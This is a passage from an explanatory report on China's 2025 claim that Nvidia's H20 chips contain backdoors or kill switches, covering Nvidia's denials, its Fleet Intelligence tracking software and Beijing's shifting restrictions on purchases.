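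Gu and colleagues found weaknesses closer to the chip, which they reported to Nvidia. When confidential computing was on, the driver and the management processor encrypted the contents of their commands but left some metadata unencrypted. An attacker who controlled the server could see when commands were sent and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. These weaknesses matter to someone who rents a chip and does not trust the cloud company. They matter less to a Chinese firm with H20s in its own data centre, because it already controls the server.

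### Could an inspection settle the question?

An inspection could prove that a chip contains a backdoor but not that it has none. A thorough inspection that found nothing would still make some kinds of backdoor much less likely.

Traffic monitoring is the cheapest method. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned about foreign chips and advised organisations to check device logs and watch for abnormal traffic, according to Geopolitechs. Monitoring could catch a server that regularly contacted an unknown address, but it would miss a switch that had never sent or received anything and could miss a small message hidden in encrypted traffic that the owner expected to see.

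Attestation can show that a chip is running the firmware Nvidia released, which would expose tampering by somebody else. But if Nvidia had put a backdoor in the official release, the chip would still pass.

Reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart or watching it run to learn how it works, can reveal more. Gu and colleagues added monitoring code to the open parts of Nvidia's driver and intercepted messages to the chip. They recorded the driver's commands to the management processor and decoded 1,588 types of command. They also read all of the more than four million addresses in a 16-megabyte control area of the H100.

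About 8% of the addresses (roughly 330,000) returned a nonzero value when confidential computing was off. Turning it on hid all but 1,042 of these. Nvidia has not published what each address does, and the researchers called on it to explain why those 1,042 remained visible.

The researchers could not observe the small processors directly because the firmware is closed. They could not be certain which one performed attestation, because an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents gave different answers. They also could not judge the security of the data that CUDA programs exchange with the chip, since that software is closed too. They were looking for weaknesses in confidential computing, not a hidden off switch, and did not report finding such a switch. An outside laboratory searching for one would also have to take much about the chip on trust.

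An audit with Nvidia's cooperation would go further. Chinese inspectors could read the source code, but they would also need to confirm that this code produced the firmware on the chips and that the silicon matched the design. Opening a chip is difficult and likely to destroy it, so they could examine only a sample. They would also have to repeat much of the software audit after every update.

Even then, a well-designed trigger could escape testing. Suppose a chip shuts down only when it receives one particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possibilities, so a laboratory that tried a billion per second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. Inspectors would realistically have to find the code that checks the number instead.

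This makes it unreasonable to demand that Nvidia prove there is no backdoor. No chip maker could do that, including Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. A regulator could reasonably ask for source code, documentation of the unexplained addresses and a way to test each update, and then decide how much remaining risk to accept.

### Why China has reason to be cautious

The United States has tampered with exported equipment before. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 National Security Agency (NSA) document leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. It described how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on the way to surveillance targets around the world, installed hidden surveillance tools, then repacked the equipment and sent it on.

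The manufacturer did not have to know about this, so the case is relevant even if Nvidia's denial of backdoors is true. But the NSA document described tampering with selected shipments, while the CAC's complaint was about the H20 as a product. Secure boot would also make it harder to alter an H20's firmware in transit without Nvidia's key, so an agency might find it easier to tamper with another part of the server.

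CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* describes a second precedent, in which the American security company RSA accepted $10 million from the NSA to use a component called Dual EC in some of its products. Dual EC generated the random numbers that encryption depends on, and its design could let someone who knew a secret value predict them. RSA denied ever intending to weaken its products.

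In 2015 investigators found that hackers had altered Dual EC in a line of Juniper Networks firewalls (which CPO Magazine wrongly attributes to RSA) and were using it for their own spying. According to the magazine, investigators suspected that the Chinese government supported the hackers. If so, Chinese officials have particularly good reason to know that backdoors can work, and Nvidia has good reason to fear that someone else would take over any backdoor it built.

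The Clipper chip of 1993 is a weaker precedent, because the US government said openly that it could decrypt messages protected by the device. Few manufacturers adopted it, a researcher showed in 1994 how users could block the government's access, and the project ended in 1996. Yuyuan Tantian argued that after this failure, Washington learned to install backdoors secretly. Dual EC gives that argument some support, although it involved encryption software rather than an off switch in a processor.

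Chinese buyers have reason to be cautious even if none of these precedents is an exact match. A company that builds an important service on H20s relies on a foreign supplier for firmware that it cannot read or replace. That supplier has to obey American law, and influential Americans have proposed using the firmware to enforce export controls. Even if the H20 has no backdoor or off switch today, a future update might add one. For a military laboratory or a power company, that risk could be enough reason to buy a slower Chinese chip.

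### Why the specific charge is still weak

China has had plenty of H20s to examine. By April 2025 it had imported almost $18 billion worth, and many of them belong to technology companies with excellent engineers. If one of these companies or a government laboratory had found an off switch, it could have shown the chip stopping on command. No one has published such a demonstration, or any suspicious code or network traffic. The Chinese government had an obvious interest in publishing a discovery when it was trying to persuade companies not to buy the chip, though it might keep one secret for a while.

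A backdoor would also have been an enormous risk for Nvidia, because its discovery in the H20 would have made customers around the world wonder about their own chips. Nvidia could have limited the hidden code to the H20 to some extent, since the August 2025 release notes list separate versions of the start-up firmware for the H20, for the H800, and for the H100 and H200. But the same notes list a single driver release for all of them, so code hidden in the driver would have reached customers in other countries, where independent researchers could have found it.

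US export policy is also hard to reconcile with a working off switch. In April 2025 the US government restricted H20 exports because it feared that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials who could disable the chips at will would have had less to fear, and might even have wanted China to depend on the chips. A small group in an intelligence agency could have kept such a switch secret from the officials who made export policy, but the CAC has offered no evidence of that either.

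## What has Nvidia denied, and what tracking has it since offered?

Nvidia has denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, but it did not rule out software that shows where a chip is. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that can locate a chip but cannot turn it off. Installing it was optional until November 2026, when Nvidia said that foreign cloud companies renting out its chips would have to use it. The requirement weakens Nvidia's earlier assurance that such tools would be optional, but it does not show that the denials were false.

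### Two replies in six days

In a short first reply on the day of the summons, Nvidia said that cybersecurity was critically important to it and that its products had no backdoors allowing remote access or control, as Qian (2025) reported in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. Nvidia did not mention tracking, although the CAC had. A chip could send out its location without letting anyone access or control it, so this reply did not really address the CAC's complaint about location.

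On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, gave a fuller answer in a post on the company's blog, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025). He began by listing uses of Nvidia's processors, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, presumably to show that a kill switch could endanger people who have nothing to do with AI. He wrote that some policymakers wanted to make kill switches compulsory, and that some people suspected the chips already had them.

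Reber was clearly answering both governments, though he did not mention China, the H20 or any American politician. His central claim was that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The denial would reassure Chinese customers, while "should not" was an argument for Washington, where Foster had proposed in May that unlicensed chips be prevented from booting. Nvidia could not have kept telling Chinese buyers that its chips had no kill switch if Congress had made it install one.

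Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) described the post mainly as opposition to an American policy idea and noted that the bill in Congress would not mandate kill switches. Reber was therefore arguing more against proposals from Foster and some think tanks than against the bill.

### How good were Reber's arguments?

Reber's main technical argument was that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, one component that can bring down a whole system. Anyone who stole or broke the control could switch off other people's chips. He contrasted this with "defense in depth", in which engineers layer several safeguards so that one flaw is not enough to compromise a system.

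This is a strong argument, and even Petrie, who supports an openly declared off switch, warned that attackers might steal a manufacturer's signing key. But Nvidia's products already depend on such a key. Someone who stole it could sign firmware that disabled chips, though they would still have to get the owners to install it. A permanent kill switch would be worse because it would already be on every chip and would need only a command to activate it.

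Reber's example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access. It relied on key escrow, in which the authorities hold copies of the keys that unlock users' messages. Reber wrote that researchers found fundamental flaws that could let attackers tamper with the system, and that the government's access made users trust it less.

The point about trust applies well to Nvidia, because foreign customers might avoid processors that Washington could disable, much as manufacturers avoided the Clipper chip. The point about hackers is weaker, because the flaw found in 1994 let users block government access but did not give criminals access. The equivalent for an AI chip would be an owner disabling the kill switch, which would worry export officials more than customers. The Clipper chip also gave the government access to private messages, while a kill switch need not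 reveal any data.

Reber argued that the Clipper chip's failure showed why companies should not build backdoors. Five days later, Yuyuan Tantian argued that the same failure had taught Washington to hide backdoors.

Reber also argued that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. He named no law but cited Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary computer processors that governments and companies worked together to fix. This is a reasonable argument against a new law requiring kill switches, but it doesn't help a Chinese regulator decide whether the H20 already has one.

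Reber's last distinction, between features that users control and a hardwired kill switch, mattered most for what Nvidia did next. He rejected comparisons between a kill switch for AI chips and the features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because phone owners control those features and can choose not to use them. He said Nvidia supported software for diagnostics, monitoring and repairs "with the user's knowledge and consent". He compared a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

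The analogy leaves out much of what American researchers had proposed. CNAS wanted users to know about the controls, and Petrie's operating licences would run in firmware rather than be hardwired. Both would still be compulsory, so Reber's objection to controls that users cannot refuse applies to them too.

### What exactly did Nvidia rule out?

Reber ended with a denial: "There are no back doors in NVIDIA chips. No kill switches. No spyware." If true, this rules out a remote off switch and any hidden function that copies users' data. It should also rule out secret location reports, if "spyware" has its usual meaning. It does not rule out accidental flaws, or a backdoor that someone inserted without Nvidia's knowledge. Most readers would take "chips" to include their firmware, but it is less clear whether Reber also meant the driver and other software on the server.

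He also wrote that product security needs "independent validation", but he cited no independent examination of the H20, so Chinese officials had only Nvidia's assurances to rely on.

Nvidia denied tracking its products again later in August, after Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some server shipments. According to OODA Loop, a spokesperson told the technology site Tom's Hardware, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Reuters had not accused Nvidia of hiding the trackers. OODA Loop thought Nvidia wanted to distance itself from the story while preparing to resume H20 sales in China.

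In December Nvidia issued a fourth denial, in the post that announced its monitoring software. The wording changed each time:

| Date | What Nvidia denied | What it did not deny |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Backdoors that allow remote access or control | Chips that report their location or other data |
| 5 August 2025 | Backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips | Monitoring that the customer knows about and accepts |
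| August 2025 | Installing "secret tracking devices" | Open tracking, or trackers that somebody else installs |
| December 2025 | "Hardware tracking technology", kill switches and backdoors | Tracking by software |

All four statements could be true at once. But a customer who had read only the first or second might have been surprised to learn four months later that Nvidia had software for locating its chips.

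### How Fleet Intelligence works

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location. Nvidia had shown the feature only in private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. A spokesperson told the site that the new service would help data-centre operators monitor the "health and inventory" of their chips, but did not mention location. Nvidia then described the service in a blog post as optional software that customers would install themselves. It made the software generally available for free in May 2026.

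NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* and the company's release announcement describe the process:

1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains Nvidia chips.
2. The operator creates a token, which works like a password, and uses it to enrol the server with Nvidia's online service.
3. The agent starts sending data to Nvidia, and the server appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes.
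4. On newer chips, the service also runs remote attestation, daily or whenever the customer asks for it, and the dashboard shows whether each chip passed.

According to Nvidia, the data the agent collects includes each chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory and errors, as well as the server's disk and network use and software versions. Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machines, which would exclude the models and documents they are processing. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting. A year of such records could still show when a company was running its biggest training jobs.

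The list does not include location. The dashboard can group servers by country or data centre, but the user guide instructs the customer to create these groups and assign the servers to them. A new server starts as "Unassigned", and a dishonest customer in Shenzhen could presumably put it in a group called Singapore. The groups therefore don't prove that the software detects where servers are, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* took them as proof.

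According to Tom's Hardware and The Decoder, both citing Reuters, the software gets independent evidence of a chip's location by measuring delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, much like the pings described earlier. It is about as accurate as other internet-based location services, so it can usually identify the country. Nvidia could also use network addresses, since its terms for a research version of the attestation service allow it to collect the customer's network address along with a key that uniquely identifies the chip.

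Nvidia does not explain in its public instructions how the software turns delays into a location, or how it deals with customers who hide their network address, so outsiders can't say how easily a smuggler could fool it. A smuggler could also choose not to install it, or run the agent in offline mode, which saves the data to local files.

Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre chips, but it offers attestation, which is signed proof of which chip is responding, only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H20 and H200 are Hopper chips, so their owners could probably use the monitoring but could not get attestation through the service. Fleet Intelligence therefore offers the weakest evidence for the chips that Chinese companies are most likely to own legally.

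This seems to be at least partly Nvidia's choice, since Hopper chips can perform attestation and researchers have demonstrated location checks on an H100. Nvidia told Reuters that Blackwell chips have stronger attestation features, which may be why it started with those chips.

Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and unable to change a chip's settings, and the user guide lists no remote shutdown function. The agent's source code is public, so Chinese engineers could inspect it, but they could not inspect the closed firmware or Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware concluded that even if Nvidia found smuggled chips in China through the service, it could not use the service to switch them off.

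### What did Nvidia tell Foster?

In an interview published by MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview in detail.

Foster also said that they "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster, a politician who wants the bill to pass, is therefore the only witness to have spoken publicly. It is also unclear which safeguards the representatives meant. The bill would accept inspections and inventory certificates as well as pings, and nobody doubts that Nvidia can keep an inventory of chips.

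The story is still plausible. Nvidia had been offering location software for months, and according to CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, the company had already called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The private remark therefore probably went only a little further than Nvidia's public statements, although MIT Technology Review considered it more than the company had ever said in public. Nvidia's trade association had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but it was speaking for the whole industry, and some of its members may find tracking harder than Nvidia does.

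Foster did not ask the representatives why Nvidia wasn't adopting tracking voluntarily. Nvidia may not have thought the problem serious enough. When the magazine asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company did not answer directly, and called diversion "insignificant" and "a drop in the bucket" next to the computing power China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range would be a fairly large share.

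### The November 2026 programme

Nvidia's public position changed within weeks. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg, that computing providers in Southeast Asia now had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia cloud partners (*Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress, Nvidia announced a broader programme.

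Nvidia will require "non-US Neocloud providers", which specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence, according to its press release. Customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It will continue to inspect some customers' sites after delivery, and is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board.

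Some news reports described the requirement differently. Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, wrote that neoclouds would have to verify the identity and location of the chips' users, whereas Nvidia's text refers only to products. A neocloud's customers can be in another country, so a chip in Malaysia could pass every location check while a company in Beijing rented it over the internet.

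Nvidia is dealing with that problem separately by applying new US remote-access rules to its sales worldwide. Under these rules, companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. Nvidia also has not said whether BIS will get the data outside audits.

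A front company like the one alleged in the Super Micro case could also avoid the requirement by saying that it did not rent out its chips and so was not a neocloud.

Companies that depend on Nvidia will probably accept the tool anyway. International Computer Concepts, an American company with an Asian hub in Malaysia, told Martin it would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips. Its sales chief also worried that the wider rules would slow business with honest customers.

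### Do these steps contradict the 2025 denials?

Fleet Intelligence does not contradict what Nvidia said about its chips. It is public, the customer installs it, and it cannot control the hardware, so it is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It also appeared months after the summons and is not evidence that the H20 was secretly reporting its location in July 2025.

The new requirement fits less well with the principle Reber defended. He had distinguished Nvidia's software from a backdoor partly because it was optional and under the user's control. A foreign neocloud will still be able to uninstall the agent or block its messages, but it may then lose access to Nvidia's products. Nvidia still has no way to disable the chips remotely, but it now insists on knowing where some of them are. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's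 description of the programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, which seems right.

The software also supports the tracking half of the CAC's original claim that tracking and remote shutdown technology were mature. Within five months of the summons, Nvidia had a working way to estimate where some of its chips were without adding hardware, so the American experts' statements about tracking look accurate. The software is not evidence for the CAC's claim about remote shutdown.

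Chinese buyers have some reason to be less reassured than in August 2025, since Nvidia has now made monitoring compulsory for one group of foreign customers while under pressure from Washington. Read literally, "non-US" would include Chinese cloud companies that rent out legally purchased chips, though Nvidia has not said whether it intends that. If it does, those companies would have to install software that sends data to an American company and helps with US government audits, which is close to what the CAC objected to.

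### Has China responded?

Chinese authorities do not appear to have commented publicly on Fleet Intelligence or the November requirement. Some December 2025 reports on the software also mentioned the CAC's questioning of Nvidia, but this referred to the July summons, not a reaction to the software.

The closest official comment came on 12 November 2026, before Nvidia announced the requirement. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States not to use the spying allegations involving Nvidia to defend limits on technology, according to EconoTimes' *China Tells U.S. Not to Use Nvidia Spy Allegations* (2026).

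## How did Beijing use the security charge to discourage purchases?

Chinese officials never publicly banned the H20. After the CAC accused Nvidia, they privately asked companies to justify buying the chip, and warned them most strongly against using it for government or security work. They later told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip and rationed the more powerful H200. The CAC never proved the charge, but it gave buyers a reason to hesitate. Officials applied it unevenly, and there are no reports that they ordered a general removal of Nvidia chips already in use or stopped Chinese companies from renting them abroad.

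### The instructions, step by step

The summons is the only step documented by an official source. All accounts of what officials told buyers afterwards come from news reports citing anonymous sources, so the later dates below are publication dates, and officials may have acted earlier.

| Date | Agency | Instruction | Reason given | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | CAC | Nvidia must explain security risks in the H20 | Vulnerabilities and backdoors | Official statement |
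| 12 August 2025 | Not named | Various companies should avoid the H20, above all for government and security work | Possible tracking and remote shutdown; Chinese alternatives | Anonymous sources |
| 17 September 2025 | CAC | Alibaba, ByteDance and others must stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | None made public | Anonymous sources |
| 5 November 2025 | Not named | New data centres with state funding must use Chinese AI chips | None made public | Anonymous sources |
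| 8 January 2026 | Not named | Companies may buy H200s for some commercial uses, but not for the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure or state-owned firms | Security | Anonymous sources |
| 8 July 2026 | Not named | Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek may buy a limited number of H200s if they explain why | Mainly the domestic chip industry, but also cybersecurity | Anonymous sources |
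| August 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency | Companies need approval to buy H200s and should keep most of them outside the mainland | Support for Chinese chip makers | Anonymous sources |

### The August 2025 letters

The best account of the first letters is a Bloomberg article, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), based on interviews with more than half a dozen people. One of them said some letters asked companies why they bought H20s instead of Chinese chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found any security problems in Nvidia's hardware.

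If the government already had proof of a backdoor, it would have had less need to ask Nvidia's customers whether they had noticed one. Officials may still have wanted more evidence, or they may have asked mainly to remind buyers of the accusation.

The warnings applied most strongly to government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Bloomberg's sources compared this to earlier limits on Tesla cars and iPhones at certain institutions. Officials were also in early talks about whether to extend the stricter guidance to other uses. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times reported the same day that Beijing was demanding that technology companies justify H20 orders.

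Bloomberg wrote on 12 August that the letters had gone out over "the past few weeks". The CAC had summoned Nvidia only 12 days earlier, so some letters may have preceded the public accusation. In that case, the campaign began before the summons, which then gave companies a public explanation for pressure some of them already faced.

Nvidia replied that the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure", and that China had never relied on American chips for government operations. If so, the strictest part of the guidance would have cost the company little. The bigger danger was that private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would also hesitate to buy the chip.

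News reports later in August said that Nvidia had told some of its suppliers to stop work on the H20. That would have been Nvidia's own decision, since the letters were addressed to Chinese buyers. The company also took China out of its third-quarter sales outlook because of the resistance to the H20, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). Its small H20 sales under the August licences, about $60 million, fit this account, but they may also have been low because Nvidia had only just received the licences and its customers had had months to look for alternatives.

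### The RTX Pro 6000D order

In September the CAC went from discouraging purchases to stopping them. It told companies to end their tests of the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia designed the chip for workstations and kept it within US export limits, but buyers can also use it for AI. Several companies had said they would buy tens of thousands. After the CAC's instruction, they told their suppliers to stop all work on the chip, according to Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*.

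Some reports overstated the order's scope. The Financial Times first wrote that it covered "all" Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word, so Bloomberg Government corrected its article *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

The CAC's involvement suggests a security concern, since security is the agency's job. But the agency did not announce the order and has not publicly made any allegation about this chip. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) points out that the order also came days after another Chinese authority found that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. A company cancelling its purchase that week would have had several reasons to think Nvidia was out of favour in Beijing.

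The trade monitor Global Trade Alert has recorded the order as an import restriction on specific firms. Its *China* entry gives the legal form as "Instrument unclear" and lists no revocation date, which also fairly describes the campaign as a whole.

### Security and the H200

In December 2025, President Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. Chinese officials then changed their position several times in a few weeks. They temporarily froze purchases and later limited them to special cases, according to The Decoder (2026).

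In between, Bloomberg reported the clearest security rule of the period. Officials planned to let companies buy H200s for certain commercial uses but, for security reasons, keep the chips out of state-owned companies, the armed forces, critical infrastructure and sensitive parts of the government (Bloomberg Law, *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter*, 2026). A longer version of the article in The Edge Singapore compares these limits to China's treatment of Apple devices and Micron's memory chips.

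Reuters then reported that Beijing had approved applications for more than 400,000 H200s while it was still settling the conditions, according to Asianet Newsable. The approvals did not lead to sales for months. In May 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said Nvidia had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

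By July, demand for computing power had persuaded officials to allow some purchases, though possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) attributes the delays partly to fears for China's own chip industry and adds that Beijing had "also cited" a cybersecurity risk. In one of the few official comments, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called for cooperation and opposed the "politicisation" of technology, but he does not mention security in the remarks quoted in the article.

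*Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that buyers had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, as they had with the H20. Analysts told Feng that Beijing was making a temporary exception to ease a shortage of chips for training. It would be odd to make that exception if the government thought someone might switch off the chips during a training run.

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 each, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland and told them they could use the chips in Hong Kong. The aim was to support Chinese chip makers, according to Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, which summarises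 a Financial Times report.

Purchases now needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, rather than from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC may still advise on these decisions, but by summer 2026 the process looked more like rationing than a security inspection.

### Why an unproven charge deters buyers

A company that receives one of these letters has to put its reasons for buying Nvidia chips in writing. If it says it has found no security problems, it vouches for a chip that the regulator has publicly called risky. If someone later finds a flaw, the manager who signed the answer will have to explain it. Buying a Chinese chip may make the company's models slower or more expensive to run, but the government is unlikely to ask the company to justify that choice.

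The company also has to consider what happens if officials go further after it has bought the chips. A rough calculation illustrates how much this matters. Officials in the Biden administration estimated that losing the H20 would make it three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies to run advanced AI models. Suppose the work costs 1 on H20s and 3 on Chinese chips. A company that buys H20s and then has to remove them loses the 1 and pays the 3 as well. If *p* is the probability of that happening, the H20 is still cheaper on average when:

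1 + 3*p* < 3

So the company should buy H20s unless it thinks the chance of having to remove them is more than two-thirds. If Chinese chips cost six times as much as H20s, that threshold rises to five-sixths. But if they cost only 20% more, a risk of about 17% is enough to make the H20 a bad purchase. A vague threat therefore becomes more effective as Chinese chips improve, provided buyers can get enough of them. In August 2025 Huawei still could not make enough to meet demand.

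This helps explain why private companies kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips while officials hinted that they should not. By contrast, a manager at a state-owned bank or power company gains little personally from cheaper computing and answers to the government that issued the warning. Officials also gave state customers their strictest instructions. After Micron failed its security review in 2023, even private companies that the ruling did not cover became cautious. In Nvidia's case, the government did not need a ruling to make state customers stop buying.

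Beijing's position was so unclear in January 2026 that Nvidia set very tough terms for Chinese customers, according to Oninvest's *China will approve purchases of Nvidia's AI chips*. Buyers therefore had to accept more of the financial risk as well as the political risk.

Over time, suspicion of Nvidia's chips can also change which chips developers write software for. Pan Helin, the industry ministry adviser who commented on the summons in August 2025, said in the interview republished by CTILS that Huawei's chips might match the H20 technically but lacked the broad compatibility of Nvidia's CUDA software. He argued that if security worries pushed users towards Chinese chips, developers would put more effort into making their programs run on them. Later buyers would then have less reason to choose Nvidia, even if nobody ever found a backdoor.

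Officials can easily relax vague guidance. The CAC has announced no finding against the H20, so it has none to withdraw. That made it easier for officials to freeze H200 purchases, approve 400,000 chips, hold up the deliveries and then let in 10,000 at a time, without explaining publicly whether the chips had become safer. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Bloomberg in August 2025 that Beijing appeared to be using "regulatory uncertainty" to steer buyers while still letting them meet real needs.

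It is hard to say how much of the effect came from the security charge itself. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that officials had urged companies to choose Chinese chips over the H20, yet Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when Washington imposed its April 2025 licence rule. That suggests that urging companies to buy Chinese was not enough on its own. But some buyers were probably stockpiling before the expected US restrictions, and by late summer 2025 Chinese officials were both asking more pointed questions and talking about backdoors. The 2025 pressure may have worked better mainly because companies thought officials were serious.

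### Did Beijing apply the charge consistently?

The August letters discouraged companies from using H20s as well as buying them, but there are no reports of a general order to remove the many already running in Chinese data centres. Those chips would be the most urgent problem if the H20 had an off switch.

Beijing came closest to an outright ban in November 2025, with a rule for state-funded data centres. Regulators ordered projects that were less than 30% complete to remove any foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). They would decide case by case on projects that were further along (investingLive, 2025).

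A 30% construction threshold makes more sense as a way to limit waste than as a security test, because replacing chips is cheaper early in construction and a nearly finished data centre probably contains more of the suspect chips. The rule also covered AMD and Intel chips, so it did not depend on the accusation against Nvidia. A government might sensibly phase out risky equipment, but it would normally start with the most sensitive sites rather than the least finished ones.

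The H200 uses the same driver as the H20, so a backdoor in that driver would affect both chips. Yet officials later let large private companies buy some H200s without publicly saying that Nvidia had answered the CAC's questions.

Beijing's treatment of less powerful products is even harder to explain on security grounds. The CAC stopped orders for tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds in 2025 but has issued no known order against the RTX Pro 5500, another export-compliant card. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Global Trade Alert lists a reported restriction in May 2026 on imports of the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming chip. Nobody has published a technical reason for treating these three products differently.

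The January 2026 plan to bar H200s from the military and critical infrastructure, while allowing them in commercial data centres, is the best evidence that officials took the risk seriously. A cautious government might do this if it could not prove that a chip was safe.

Some institutions close to the military went on using Nvidia chips, although one would expect them to worry about a backdoor. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) also reports that the university's cybersecurity school awarded two contracts in January to rent servers with eight H200s each.

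The university bought the chips for its management school, and it may not count as a military body under Chinese rules. But it disclosed the purchase on its own website, so it was evidently not hiding the chips from Beijing. Another Reuters review, republished by LexisNexis, found that dozens of Chinese universities and research institutes had bought or tried to buy H200s. One of them, a medical university run by the Chinese air force, invited bids for eight.

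Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. These companies have less protection than those with their own H20s, because a foreign operator controls the server and they cannot isolate it or inspect its network traffic. If Beijing's main fear were that Washington could track chips or shut them down, it should have been at least as worried about the rented chips.

The known limits on renting come from the American side. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Beijing, by contrast, had just encouraged Chinese companies to use their H200s in Hong Kong. Moving the chips there keeps them off mainland networks, and Chinese law already restricts some data transfers abroad, but the move would not stop a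 hidden switch from interrupting ByteDance's work.

Chinese state media had also changed their emphasis by then. Xiang Ligang, who had warned in 2025 that tracking functions would ruin Nvidia's business, was now discussing the political scrutiny the company faced in the United States. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) presents Washington's limits on chips and overseas computing as the main threat to Nvidia.

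The restrictions vary more with the type of customer than with any known weakness in a chip. Some of this is consistent with a real security policy, because a military laboratory has more to lose than a video app. The RTX orders and the 30% rule are much harder to reconcile with one.

### The position in late 2026

In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and smaller numbers had reached the mainland through intermediaries. Reuters attributed the delay to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology and did not report any new claim about backdoors.

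Chinese companies still wanted the chips. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, such as the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Even if Beijing now approved large imports, Chinese buyers could not count on Nvidia to send more chips.

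## Did the US proposals cause China's restrictions or help to justify them?

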